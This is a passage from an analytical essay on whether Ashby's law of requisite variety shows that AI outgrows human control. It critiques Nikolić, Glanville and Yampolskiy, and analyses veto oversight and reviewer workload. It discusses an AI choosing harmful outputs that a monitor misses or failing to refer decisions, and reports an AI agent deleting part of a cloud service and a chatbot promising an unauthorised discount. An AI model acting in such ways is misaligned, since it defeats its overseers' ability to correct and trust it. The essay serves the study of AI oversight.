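|---|---|---|---|
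| Three-word sentences | 2 × 10¹¹ | 38 | 9 |
| Five-word sentences | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 61 | 14 |
| Four familiar objects | 10¹⁶ | 54 | 12 |
| Four objects, each in 10,000 forms | 10⁶⁴ | 213 | 47 |

The last number should be 10³², because 10,000 categories in 10,000 forms make 10⁸ possibilities for each of the four objects. Nikolić raised 10¹⁶ to the fourth power instead of 10⁸. With either number, vision requires far more than the 10²² states of his three-level brain, so the remedy also fails by his own standard.

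He makes a similar mistake in his example of a device that stores a million characters. He says it can hold 10¹⁵⁶ different texts, which is a million to the power of 26. The correct number is 26 to the power of a million, which has 1.4 million digits. He also says that a network's variety grows in proportion to its size, so that a two-level brain with 10²² states would weigh 15 million kilograms. The number of bits does grow in proportion to size, but doubling the number of synapses squares the number of joint states.

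The corrected figure of 24^(10¹⁴) counts the different brains that someone could have, not the responses available to one brain. Only one of these settings is in use at a time, as with the 19,683 settings of the exclusive-or network. With learning switched off, as in H.M.'s case, the synapses stay at one setting, and only the activity of the neurons changes from one sentence to the next. That activity also has plenty of states, since sixty-one neurons that either fire or stay silent have enough patterns to give every five-word sentence its own.

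### The argument as a claim about lookup tables

Nikolić suggests thinking of memory as a set of templates against which the brain matches each input. Comparing sentences with bits makes sense if the brain is a lookup table with a separate entry for every sentence, and the entries follow no pattern. Storing just a yes or a no for each five-word sentence would then take 1.8 × 10¹⁸ bits, about 4,000 times the capacity Nikolić gives for the brain. The three-word sentences would fit easily, with more than 2,000 bits to spare for each answer.

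On this reading, the limit holds for any design. A memory of 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits has 2^(4.6 × 10¹⁴) possible settings, but there are 2^(1.8 × 10¹⁸) ways to assign a yes or a no to every sentence, so a system with that memory can represent only a tiny fraction of them.

Once slow learning stops, the behaviour of a T₃-agent, which has three levels, depends on its input and on what it has stored, including its rules for rapid readjustment. If it stores the same 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits as a T₂-agent, it has the same limit of 2^(4.6 × 10¹⁴) different rules it can follow. A third level therefore adds no room for storing unrelated answers, and two levels already have ample states for telling inputs apart.

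People can't be using such a table, because they could never have filled it. Hearing every five-word sentence once, at one per second, would take 58 billion years.

### Doing without the table

Addition shows how a system can work without storing a separate answer for every input. There are 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, about 40,000 times the number of states Nikolić estimates for the brain. A table of all their sums would need 10²⁰ entries. A child who adds in columns needs only 200 entries, one for each combination of two digits and a possible carry (10 × 10 × 2), and reuses them for each column. The child has to remember only one carry at a time and gets every sum right, including sums nobody has worked out before.

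This works because the sums follow a pattern. Sentences do too, though less strictly. Someone who knows all five words in "old dogs chase young cats", and how word order works in English, can understand the sentence without having met it before. With a vocabulary of the size Nikolić assumes, learning one more adjective adds about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ five-word sentences but requires storing only one more word. Idioms are an exception. Nobody can work out what an idiom like "kick the bucket" means from its parts, so each one has to be stored separately.

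Images have the same kind of structure. Nikolić imagines a car that can appear in 10 shapes, 10 sizes, 10 orientations, 10 colours and 10 patterns of shading. A system that stores a template for each combination needs 100,000 templates, but one that detects the five properties separately needs only 50. It can reuse those 50 anywhere in the picture, as image networks do with their filters.

Much of the variety in what people see also needs no separate response. A driver should brake at a red light whatever its size or shade and wherever it appears in the windscreen. Under Ashby's law, a thousand views of one red light count as a single disturbance. Recognising them all as a red light may be computationally hard, but it doesn't require more responses.

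Using structure doesn't have to be slow. Five copies of a word recogniser can work on five words at the same time, and neurons work in parallel anyway. This answers a defender who could reply that people grasp a scene or a sentence at once, with no time to work through it step by step. Nikolić does stress speed, and notes that people need a slow search to find the one letter that differs between two long random strings.

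None of this guarantees that a network will find the structure in its training data. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and when Nikolić wrote in 2015, it was reasonable to doubt that it would.

### The prediction and the language models of 2026

In his most definite prediction, Nikolić wrote that a simulated network with 100 billion neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 4.6 bits per synapse could give a different response to every three-word sentence but not to every five-word sentence.

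By Nikolić's way of counting, a language model with only a billion 16-bit parameters has 6.6 × 10¹³ states. There are about 28,000 times as many five-word sentences, yet such a model can repeat practically any of them on request and can usually say who did what to whom.

The best models of late 2026 answer questions about long documents and photographs, finish software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and prove theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. They came from applying new algorithms and architectures and more computation to deep learning, the route he said could not work. He allowed that two-level systems might succeed with "prohibitively large" resources, but he had in mind a brain ten million times the normal size. The largest open model in the tests of factual knowledge described earlier has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at 16 bits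 each take up about an eighteenth of the storage he assigned to one ordinary brain.

Some leading researchers think current methods won't reach human ability across the board. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that scaling language models alone will not lead to human-level AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the field is back in an "age of research". The doubts it reports could turn out to be right, but they concern the structure of language models and the way they learn, not a shortage of states.

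### Attention as the missing level

The natural defence of Nikolić's conclusion is that language models succeeded because they already have a third level. He asked for mechanisms that quickly change a network's properties in response to its inputs, and attention comes close to that. In a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, attention computes how much each token should draw on each earlier token. When the model processes "Ann thanked Mary because she had helped", it can give "Mary" a large weight at the word "she". The parameters used to compute these weights are fixed after training, but the model computes new weights for each text as it processes it.

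Models can also learn within the context window, the text that a model can take into account at once. If a prompt defines a few invented words, the model can use them correctly in new sentences without any change to its parameters. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* raises the possibility that examples in a prompt only help a model retrieve ideas from its training, since models did badly on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a new rule from a few examples. That evidence is now weaker, because the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, rose from a few percent to 54% during 2025.

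It is fair to call attention a fast level, but this does little to defend the 2015 paper, because deep learning already used fast control of this kind. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces gating, in which a network computes from its input how much of a signal to let through, back to early designs such as LSTMs, which date from 1997. If gates and attention count as a third level, then some deep learning systems were T₃-agents before Nikolić wrote, and he was wrong to say that researchers had to look beyond deep learning. If they don't count, then T₂-agents are now doing what he said they couldn't.

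Nikolić published a journal version of the argument in 2017, *Why Deep Neural Nets Cannot Ever Match Biological Intelligence*, and repeated in a 2021 talk, *Artificial neural networks do not adequately mimic whatever is going on*, that the best AI was still no match for the brain. In a more recent interview, *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research. Q&A with Danko Nikolić*, he credits AI with only two levels, networks and learning algorithms. He says it lacks what he calls stateful gates, which would rewire a network for a second or so. He doesn't discuss attention or the number of states there.

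He might use the word "stateful" to distinguish his gates from a transformer, because his gates would hold their settings for a while, whereas a transformer recomputes its attention weights for each token. Newer models make that distinction less clear. Raschka's *Gated Attention* describes designs, used in models such as Qwen3.5, that typically have three layers with a running state for every layer of gated attention. The state is a grid of numbers that the layer rewrites after each token and applies to the next one much as it would apply ordinary weights.

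Nikolić also makes a weaker claim in the interview than in the paper. He now grants that brute force "works to some degree" and objects mainly to its cost, which he expects to grow astronomically. He says stateful gates would let small networks learn from little data and use little energy. That could well be true, since brains run on about 20 watts, and Qiu and colleagues found that adding a simple gate after the attention step consistently improved their models. Training networks with and without stateful gates on the same data and comparing their performance would test the claim.

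## The argument that an AI with more states must escape control

Nikolić complained that machines have too few states, but other writers argue that they have, or will soon have, too many for people to control. The most sweeping argument of this kind is in *The Value of being Unmanageable* (2000), where the cybernetician Ranulph Glanville argued that even modest systems have more states than anybody could ever control. He had school classes and the internet in mind rather than AI, and he welcomed the conclusion because he thought that things we can't control surprise us and make us more creative.

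### Bremermann's limit

Glanville's argument depends on a physical limit that the mathematician Hans Bremermann proposed in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962). Bremermann considered a computer that represents information with different levels of energy. Its total energy is at most mc², its mass times the square of the speed of light. According to quantum mechanics, telling two energy levels apart within t seconds requires a gap between them of about h/t or more, where h is Planck's constant. A computer of mass m can therefore process at most about mc²/h bits per second, or less than 2 × 10⁴⁷ for each gram. A computer as heavy as the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10⁹³ bits.

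A board of 20 by 20 lamps, each on or off, has 2⁴⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹²⁰. Ashby used this example and put the limit for the whole universe at 10¹⁰⁰, which even this small system exceeds. In *A (Cybernetic) Musing*, Glanville reasons that a controller needs at least as many states as the thing it controls, and that nobody could build a controller with as many states as the board, which would mean that nobody could control the lamps.

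But 10¹²⁰ is a number of states, while Bremermann's limit is a number of bits. The lamps have a variety of only 400 bits. A panel of 400 switches, one for each lamp, would fit on a wall and have exactly as many settings as the lamps have states.

In *Transcomputability, (Glanville's corollary of) Ashby's law of requisite variety and epistemic processes*, Fischer (2018) argues that Glanville confuses controlling a system with going through all its states. A lecturer can set eight groups of lights with eight switches without trying all 256 combinations. Experts solve a Rubik's Cube in well under 100 moves, although stepping through every configuration at one turn per second would take 100 times the age of the universe. Fischer's computer screen has about 5.2 million pixels with 30 bits of colour each, so it can show 2^155,520,000 pictures. The computer still sets every pixel 60 times a second,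 which takes about 9.3 billion bits per second. Fischer agrees with Glanville that teachers and designers should give up strict control, but for ethical reasons, not because of the number of states.

In Fischer's examples, people know which state they want, have a method for reaching it, or will settle for one that is good enough. Finding the best state can be much harder. Glanville also considers a room made of five materials, each of which could be any of 10²⁰ combinations of chemical elements. That makes 10¹⁰⁰ possible rooms, and he is right that nobody could find the best one by testing them all.

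Bremermann concluded from his limit that faster computers would not solve problems like this and that people would have to find better methods. The blog post *Transcomputational Problems* gives an example from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. His first program was meant to move a chess knight to every square of the board once by trying all the routes, but he realised that this would take about 10²⁵ years. An old rule of thumb, to move next to the square with the fewest onward moves, usually finds a route straight away.

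### Finding one atom in the universe

Ashby had shown how much difference the search method can make. He imagined searching the visible universe for one particular atom out of about 10⁷³. A machine that tested a million atoms a second would need about 3 × 10⁵⁷ centuries. One can instead ask which half of the universe contains the atom, then divide that half again, and so on. Each answer halves the number of candidates, so about 243 answers are enough. At one answer per second, the search takes just over four minutes.

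Ashby adds the condition "assuming it possible". The searcher needs a way to learn which half contains the atom without examining every atom in it. Nobody has one in reality, so the four-minute figure illustrates the method and is not a practical estimate.

Ashby then asks when a similar shortcut works for choosing a machine's settings. Suppose a machine has 50 dials with 25 positions each, which makes about 10⁷⁰ settings. If each dial affects only its own part of the machine, and the owner can see whether that part is working, the owner can set the dials one at a time, in at most 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials. Ashby calls such a machine reducible. If the machine does nothing until every dial is right, which is what designers of passwords and safes aim for, the owner may have to try all 10⁷⁰ settings.

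Ashby thought that most of the world is reducible and that we take this for granted. Turning a page of his book does not make the lights change or the table move. If everything affected everything else, he wrote, regulation would be so difficult as to be impossible.

A neural network is not reducible in this simple sense, because changing one parameter can affect its answers to many questions. But training has another shortcut, which is to calculate the direction of change that would reduce the error for each parameter and then adjust all the parameters together. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 trillion) possible settings, and developers find good ones in months. However, they find settings that score well on whatever they measure, and safety is much harder to measure than prediction accuracy.

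### Requisite variety in arguments about AI

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy cites Ashby's law in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. The law is a small part of his case. His own proof begins with the order "Disobey!", which an AI violates whether it obeys or disobeys. He then surveys impossibility results from 13 fields, including voting theory, physics and astronomy. Ashby's law appears under control theory, next to Touchette and Lloyd's theorem and the good regulator theorem. Yampolskiy also quotes a statement that a good model and a sufficient range of responses do not guarantee effective regulation.

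He sets a high standard for control. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and says that there is no such thing as partial safety when human survival is at stake. A journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps the worst case and the conclusion. By this standard, one contradictory order is enough to show that control of an AI is incomplete, but the same test would also show that an owner's control of an obedient dog is incomplete.

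One of the passages he quotes from Ashby fits this standard better. A thermostat detects disturbances only through the errors they cause in the temperature. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would get no information and could not go on working, so a regulator of this type can never be perfect. Small errors do no harm in the water-bath. The limitation is serious only where the first error is already a disaster. An overseer who learns about an AI's mistakes from their consequences can correct a bad film recommendation, but not the release of a deadly virus.

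Yampolskiy makes two claims when he applies cybernetics to AI in his own words. One is that people would need to model a superintelligent system to control it, and that they can't. But the model that the good regulator theorem requires can be very coarse, since any number of the system's states can share one response. The thermostat in effect sorts every possible state of the water into "too cold" and "warm enough".

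He also claims that an AI needs an enormous range of responses to be safe in an unpredictable world, but that nobody can limit its outputs without taking away some of the variety it needs. This would follow if every possible output were the right response to some situation. But if we added a column of disastrous outcomes to Ashby's nine-row table and then forbade the regulator to use it, the regulator could still do everything it could do before. The difficulty is specifying in advance which outputs will never be needed.

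*The Queen's Dilemma* gives the law a more central place. The reader who asked for an explanation guessed that the human was meant to be the regulator and the AI the source of disturbances, and that a more capable AI had more moves available. He asked how the author related capability to variety. The author replied in terms of channel capacity, which Ashby had shown limits regulation. In the author's picture, advanced AIs fill the environment and produce disturbances, and people need a channel large enough to keep those disturbances from reaching what they want to preserve. The author conceded that this might seem a bit alien to the usual idea of control.

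This is a better argument than the one from the number of states, because it concerns what reaches people and how much they can respond to. But the reply leaves out capability, which the reader had asked about. A more capable AI doesn't necessarily produce more bits of disturbance. A program that types letters and spaces at random produces about 4.75 bits per character, while the information theorist Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English contains about one. Good writing is more predictable than random letters, but much more likely to persuade somebody to do something.

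Some writers replace "variety" with "complexity", which makes Ashby's law sound more relevant to AI. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) credits the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam with noticing that the two words can be synonyms. It generalizes Ashby's law to a "law of requisite complexity", by which a controller must be at least as complex as what it controls.

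Variety and complexity are not synonyms on Gershenson's own definition. He defines complexity as the product of emergence, which is entropy on a scale from zero to one, and self-organization, which is high when entropy is low. Pure noise has maximum entropy and no self-organization, so its complexity is zero. Under his law, a controller facing pure noise would therefore need no complexity, whereas under Ashby's it would need the most variety. Gershenson does have some evidence that his measure is useful. In work on self-organizing traffic lights, the lights were more complex than the traffic at almost all densities. They fell furthest short of the theoretical optimum at the densities where they were less complex than the traffic. But that evidence only concerns traffic lights, and a proof about variety doesn't automatically apply to complexity.

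### The argument in three steps

Put together, these ideas suggest a simple argument:

1. The AI has more states than its overseers.
2. A regulator needs at least as much variety as the system it regulates.
3. Controlling an AI means regulating it.

Therefore the overseers cannot control the AI, and it escapes.

The first step may not be true. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, about a twenty-ninth of the 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits that Nikolić assigned to the synapses of one brain. Future models may well exceed that figure, but three 20-terabyte hard disks already do, with 4.8 × 10¹⁴ bits, and nobody expects them to escape control. If the overseers' equipment counts along with their brains, they can always regain the lead by buying more disks.

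Running a million copies of a model does not increase the number of states its parameters can be in, because every copy has the same parameter values. The copies can be working on different things, which adds states. It also adds work for the overseers, but how much depends on what the copies are doing.

### States that disturb nobody

The second step is the loose version of Ashby's law that Nikolić and others use. The theorem itself concerns only the number of disturbances, and most of a system's internal states are not disturbances.

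A mole of helium, about four grams, has an entropy of roughly 10²⁵ bits at room temperature. That is more than 20 billion times the estimate for the synapses in a brain. A steel cylinder can still hold the gas for years with a valve that is either open or shut, so controlling a system does not require matching its number of states.

The owner of the cylinder wants the helium to stay inside, and nearly all arrangements of the atoms press on the walls in nearly the same way. In the corrected form of Ashby's law, log k is therefore almost as large as the variety of the gas. Only a few disturbances matter, such as a fire or a damaged valve. Ashby writes that the difficulty of regulating large systems usually comes from the variety of the disturbances rather than from size itself, which people blame partly because it is easy to see. Large systems often have more disturbances, because each part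 may start in an unknown state or let in something from outside. But a large system with few disturbances can be easy to regulate.

Glanville overlooks the same distinction in his example of the classroom. He assumes that each brain has about a billion states, so the teacher has a variety of 30 bits and a class of thirty has about 900. In his account, old-fashioned schools closed this gap by making pupils more alike, with uniforms, rows of desks and a rule against talking. But a teacher who wants the class to learn long division doesn't have to determine which of a billion states each pupil is in. The pupils may all be thinking about different things and still get the sum right. If half of them get it wrong in the same way, one explanation may help all of that half.

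Much of what happens inside an AI is equally harmless. A model that can only approve or reject a loan has two possible outputs, whether it has a thousand parameters or a trillion, so each decision contributes at most one bit of disturbance. Most models have far more possible outputs. A text of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take any of about 2^16,600 forms, though many of these would have the same effect on the reader.

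One objection to the helium example is that a gas doesn't look for a way out, and an AI might. This is a good objection, but it isn't about the number of states. The chance that all the atoms in a mole of gas will be in the left half of the container at a given moment is about 1 in 2 to the power of 6 × 10²³. A hand pump has far fewer states than the gas, but it can put nearly all the atoms there in a minute or so. The ability to find the rare sequence of actions that gets it out could make an AI hard to contain. This ability is optimization power, and a system with relatively few states may have plenty of it.

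Even a simple system without intelligence can get out of control. In 1988 the graduate student Robert Morris released a small program that copied itself from one computer to another over the internet. It spread much faster than he intended, and by a common estimate it disabled about 6,000 machines, a tenth of those connected at the time. The program had far fewer states than Morris, but it escaped his control because each copy could make more copies and he had no way to recall them.

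### One veto against a million outputs

Suppose an AI can produce a million different outputs, each of which would have a different effect if somebody carried it out. An overseer sees each output and either allows it or blocks it:

| | Allow | Block |
|---|---|---|
| **Output 1** | effect 1 | nothing happens |
| **Output 2** | effect 2 | nothing happens |
| **…** | … | … |
| **Output 1,000,000** | effect 1,000,000 | nothing happens |

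The outputs have a variety of 20 bits and the overseer's responses have a variety of one bit, yet an overseer who always blocks gets the same result every time. The uncorrected law wrongly puts the minimum variety of the results at 19 bits, or about half a million different effects. The corrected law sets no minimum, because a single outcome fills the whole second column and log k is therefore 20 bits.

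In vetoing, one part of a system rejects what another part offers until something acceptable turns up. Ashby called this perhaps the most obvious form of selection, and he thought a machine built to select would have to work this way.

Always blocking is safe but makes the AI useless. Suppose 1,000 of the million outputs are harmful and the other 999,000 are useful. The results then depend on how well the overseer can tell them apart:

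| Overseer | Harmful outputs allowed | Useful outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 0 | 999,000 |
| Allows everything | 1,000 | 0 |
| Blocks half at random | 500 | 499,500 |
| Catches 90% of harmful outputs, blocks 5% of useful ones | 100 | 49,950 |
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 |

The last three overseers all use the same two responses but differ in what they know about the outputs. Adding a third response would not remove that difference.

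A perfect overseer needs little information. If all the outputs are equally likely, the right decision is nearly always to allow, and the decisions carry an average of only 0.011 bits each. But entropy measures only how much information an answer contains, and even a small amount can be very hard to get. Whether a long program contains a hidden flaw is a yes-or-no question, so the answer is one bit at most, but a team of experts may take weeks to find it.

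The overseer in the fourth row also does much worse if the AI doesn't choose its outputs at random. It misses 100 harmful outputs, and an AI with a harmful goal that could identify them could produce one every time. The overseer's catch rate would then fall from an average of 90% of harmful outputs to zero, although neither side would have gained any states.

A veto works only if it stops the output and doing nothing is safe. It can't stop an AI that acts before anybody has read its output or through some other route. If an AI runs a power grid, blocking its output could cause a blackout. The overseer then needs a safe alternative for each situation, such as a simpler control program or a human operator who can take over, and may need several. Somebody also needs time to make these decisions.

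A related argument, from the online discussion *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, is that keeping an AI's effects acceptable requires feedback, and that a complex machine would interact with a more complex world in more ways than anybody could measure and model. This is true, but it is also true of the water-bath, where nobody has to model every draught in the room because the thermostat can measure the temperature directly and correct it. The argument is stronger where nobody can measure what matters, or where the harm appears too late to undo. A slow decline in people's ability to think for themselves might be an example of both.

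### Control through design

The third step, that controlling an AI means regulating it, brings to mind people who watch a finished machine and react to what it does. In Ashby's view, people also control a machine when they decide what kind to build. He treated designing a machine as selecting one from the set of possible machines. A buyer who chooses one of three radios, an engineer who chooses one of three circuits and an owner who turns a three-way switch inside the radio all make the same selection of 1.6 bits.

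A selection made once can keep working for a long time. Ashby considers a series of disturbances, each of which is *a*, *b* or *c*. A series of 400 can take 3⁴⁰⁰ forms, a variety of 634 bits, and complete regulation may require a different series of responses to each. The designer only has to build a machine that responds to *a* with α, *b* with β and *c* with γ. There are 27 rules of this kind, so choosing the right one takes 4.75 bits rather than 634. The rest of the variety in the machine's responses comes from the disturbances.

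Ashby also denied that the maker's own capacity limits what a regulator can do. He gave the example of sociologists who want to regulate the social and economic world but have only human capacities. He wrote that they can build a regulator with more capacity than they have, so regulation in stages can amplify the capacity they began with. A chess program that beats its programmers is an example of such amplification.

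However, the machine also repeats any mistake in the design. If the designer of Ashby's regulator chooses the wrong one of the 27 rules, the regulator may give the wrong response 400 times in a row. Developers of modern AI choose the rules indirectly, through the training data and what they reward, and they only partly understand the rules of the resulting network. The network may behave well in every test and still do something unexpected in a situation the tests left out.

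Yampolskiy discusses design in connection with Rice's theorem, which says that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, such as never producing a harmful output. AI safety researchers reply that they don't have to deal with every possible program, because they can design one that they are able to check. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that the task is not to take a finished superintelligent machine and work out how to control it, and that if it were, "we would be toast".

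Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but expects a different outcome in practice. He notes that a leading machine learning conference had about 10,000 participants, while its safety workshop had up to 100. He infers that safety-minded researchers have about a 1% chance of building the first general AI. Even if they are ten times as productive as everyone else, the chance rises only to 9%, which leaves a 91% chance of "an arbitrary AI".

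Attendance at a workshop is a poor guide to who will build the most advanced systems, because a few companies build them, and those companies also employ safety researchers. Even designers who care little about safety don't build arbitrary systems. They want customers to use the system, so they train it to follow instructions and correct it when it doesn't. This gives them an incentive to remove faults that customers notice, but much less incentive to remove hidden ones. Yampolskiy's worry is reasonable, but it concerns who designs AI and how carefully, rather than how many states the AI has.

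The number of states doesn't determine how hard a design is to check. Yampolskiy gives a program that plays noughts and crosses as an example of an AI that people can verify completely. A program that adds ten-digit numbers has far more possible inputs, but a short proof can show that it is correct for all of them. A neural network with a few thousand parameters may be much harder to check than the adding program, because nobody can describe as precisely what it is supposed to do and why it does it.

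### Losing control without anyone gaining it

Even if the overseers fail and the results are no longer acceptable, the AI doesn't necessarily determine what happens, though the argument's conclusion that it has "escaped" suggests that it does. A car is out of control when its driver faints, but nothing else has taken control of it. In Ashby's small game, a regulator who can't see the rows loses two games in three, but D, who picks a row before the regulator moves, can't choose the outcome either.

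Unsteered failures, like the car crash, can be terrible, but they call for different precautions than an opponent does. Several safety devices that are unlikely to fail at the same time help protect against accidents, but an opponent may look for the one situation in which they all fail.

If the second step of the argument were true, an AI could never control humanity, because it could not match humanity's variety. At 4.6 × 10¹⁴ bits per brain, eight billion people have about 4 × 10²⁴ bits, more than 200 billion times as many as a trillion-parameter model. Glanville goes further, saying that a controller and what it controls must have exactly the same variety, because each affects the other, as a thermostat's switch and its heater do. On his version, if the two sides differ in variety, neither controls the other. This is not reassuring, because an AI wouldn't have to match the states of eight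 billion brains to do a great deal of damage, just as its overseers wouldn't have to match the states of its parameters to switch it off.

Steering requires skill, and it is possible with fewer options than the other side has. A chess master who starts without a queen has fewer possible moves than a beginner with all the pieces, but will usually win, because the extra moves are of little use to a player who can't choose well among them. Reaching checkmate against many different defences shows that the master is steering the game better than any single win does. Flint's definition of an optimizing system suggests a similar test for an AI. One can block the route by which it reached some result, or start it from a different situation, and see whether it still reaches that result.

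## Which limits on human oversight remain

Human overseers can make only a limited number of decisions a day, and a more capable AI may find something they overlooked. These limits remain even though overseers don't need as many states as the AI. Arguments based on these limits are stronger than arguments that compare numbers of states.

### How many decisions people must make

The essay that explained requisite variety with a robot vacuum cleaner also argues that people may think too slowly to oversee a growing AI system. It defines requisite variety as the size of the smallest set of responses that covers every disturbance.

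The owner of the vacuum cleaner needed four buttons for four rooms. If the machine responded to sequences of presses, two buttons would be enough, because two presses in a row can form four different sequences. But as long as the sequences have a maximum length, the owner can choose between only a limited number of rooms.

The definition counts how many different responses people need, not how often they have to choose one. Suppose an AI refers 1,000 cases a day to people, and the right answer is always "yes", "no" or "wait". The requisite variety is three, however hard the cases are. The definition gives a limit on thinking speed only if we treat the whole day's cases as one disturbance, which may require any of 3¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of answers. People then have to supply up to 1,585 bits a day, and more if there are more cases.

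The essay imagines people overseeing a very capable AI that always tells the truth, recognises every potential problem and asks them whenever it is unsure. It describes four possible outcomes as the system grows. The AI could have more questions than people can answer, and people would then lose control even though it is cooperative. People could enhance their own minds and keep up. The number of important questions per day could stay about the same. Or people could eventually tell the AI enough about what they want that it no longer needs to ask.

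Which of these happens depends on how many questions reach people, which the AI's size doesn't determine. Suppose a system takes a million actions a day and refers one in 10,000 to people. At 20 minutes each, those 100 decisions take 33 hours, or a day's work for about four people. If the system grows a hundredfold and refers the same share, it needs more than 400 people. If the larger system refers only one action in a million, four people are still enough.

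Falling slightly behind each day also leads to long delays. If 110 questions arrive each day and people can answer only 100, after a year 3,650 are waiting, and a new question waits more than a month for an answer.

The essay seems too pessimistic when it says we would be "extremely lucky" if the number of important decisions stayed constant, since organisations arrange this on purpose. The head of a company with 100,000 employees doesn't make a thousand times as many decisions as the head of a company with 100. Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, explain that a hierarchy can work this way because it filters out details that don't matter for high-level decisions. But they add that those details may matter for small local decisions, so they argue that soldiers who deal with local threats should make many decisions themselves.

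Under this kind of oversight, the AI makes the small decisions and also judges which decisions are important enough to refer to people. The essay assumes that it does this perfectly and honestly. Without that assumption, a short list of referred decisions might mean that few important ones came up, or that the AI failed to refer them.

According to Ashby, when a large system produces more variety than regulators can handle, they can lower their standards, increase their capacity or find a constraint that makes the disturbances less varied than they seemed. If 9,000 of 10,000 questions turn out to be the same question about different customers, one ruling settles all 9,000. If regulators can do none of these things, they have to choose what to neglect. An ecologist with limited capacity may decide to control outbreaks of a disease and leave its spread alone. Ashby compared the limit that capacity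 places on regulation to Shannon's limit on communication channels, which a skilled engineer can approach but never exceed.

### Regulators that build regulators

A person can also increase the available capacity by building a machine. In one of Ashby's examples, a water-bath needs its temperature corrected up or down 100 times a day for a year, which takes 36,500 decisions of one bit each. If building a thermostat takes the owner 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat then provides 36,500 bits of selection over the year, about 36 times as much as went into building it.

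Ashby compares this to a crane, whose driver directs the lifting while fuel supplies the energy. Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator cannot create capacity out of nothing, just as a crane cannot create energy under the law of conservation of energy, but both can draw on another source. The thermostat gets its information about the temperature from the water, so the owner doesn't have to relay it.

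In another example, twenty men must keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. If each room needs a one-minute adjustment every ten minutes, the men can make only a tenth of the adjustments. But if air conditioners make them, and each machine needs a day's servicing every 100 days, twenty mechanics are just enough. Ashby adds that a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to regulate the rooms at a third level.

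This is a good reply to the argument from thinking speed, and it supports the essay's fourth possibility, in which people tell the AI what they want only once. The essay says this could take fairly little information or about as much as it takes to describe a human brain. In the second case, the AI might have to simulate people and consult them about major decisions.

The owner also has to choose the right machine. Ashby describes someone whose equipment is disturbed by hundreds of voltage fluctuations a second, far too many to correct by hand. A catalogue offers a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. Picking the stabiliser from these three takes only 1.6 bits of selection. The choice solves the problem for years, but only because the catalogue describes its products correctly.

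Developers who use AI to make other AI safer may not have a reliable list of the faults to look for. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how the AI model Claude trained other models, without step-by-step human direction, to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery. Claude acts here as a regulator that builds other regulators, and it can run far more experiments than its overseers could. The overseers judge the results largely by benchmark scores, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of such research "enormously challenging". A model could score well and still have a fault that none of the benchmarks test for.

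### Four conditions for being in control

Overseers can lose control even if they have enough time for every decision. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals that wouldn't come about anyway and to reach them reliably. The first of their four conditions for control is the ability to set and change goals. AI can weaken this ability by changing what people want, as when a recommendation system draws someone into extremism, or by making a company overestimate what it can achieve.

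Human oversight also requires a working control loop, in which somebody senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts. Sensing has failed when facial recognition errors led police to arrest the wrong people. Deciding may fail when officers under time pressure defer to a flawed AI recommendation. Acting may fail when an AI agent does something nobody asked for. In December 2025, one deleted and rewrote part of Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than 13 hours.

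AI can upset requisite variety by producing more disturbances, such as fake evidence that courts have to examine and low-quality papers that journals have to review. It can also leave an organisation with fewer ways to respond. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its human agents. But service got much worse in unusual cases, and Klarna started hiring people again. The number of conversations had made the assistant look like a better replacement than it was, because most needed only a few kinds of answer.

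The remaining condition is that the goals of the parts fit those of the whole. This condition was not met when Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline's policy didn't allow.

Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do (effective variety), and say that Ashby's law concerns effective variety. For example, a heater that could warm a room in a blizzard has more intrinsic than effective variety if its owner has set it never to run at full power.

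A reviewer who can approve or reject but approves everything has an intrinsic variety of one bit and an effective variety of zero. One of their cases illustrates the difference. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. The company's investigation found that the slogan allegedly came from an AI tool. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, but some reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval.

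Effective variety still doesn't measure whether decisions are good. A reviewer who blocks every good slogan and approves every bad one uses both answers and has an effective variety of one bit, the same as a perfect reviewer.

Elsewhere, Chin and colleagues use the term more broadly and say that a system can lack effective variety because it fails to respond appropriately. This covers correct selection, but effective variety is then no longer a number we can compare with the variety of the environment. Saying that a system needs enough of it becomes nearly the same as saying that the system must respond correctly to succeed.

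An experiment they cite as a loss of variety has the same problem. People practised fractions with an AI assistant, which the experimenters then took away without warning. These people solved 57% of the test problems, while those who had never had an assistant solved 73%. Everyone could still write down any number as an answer, so the first group had lost some of the skill or persistence needed to find the right one. This is a serious worry for oversight because people who rely on AI to check an AI's work may get worse at noticing when the check is wrong. The framework can account for this loss, but as a problem of decision-making rather than variety.

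### The one disturbance without an answer

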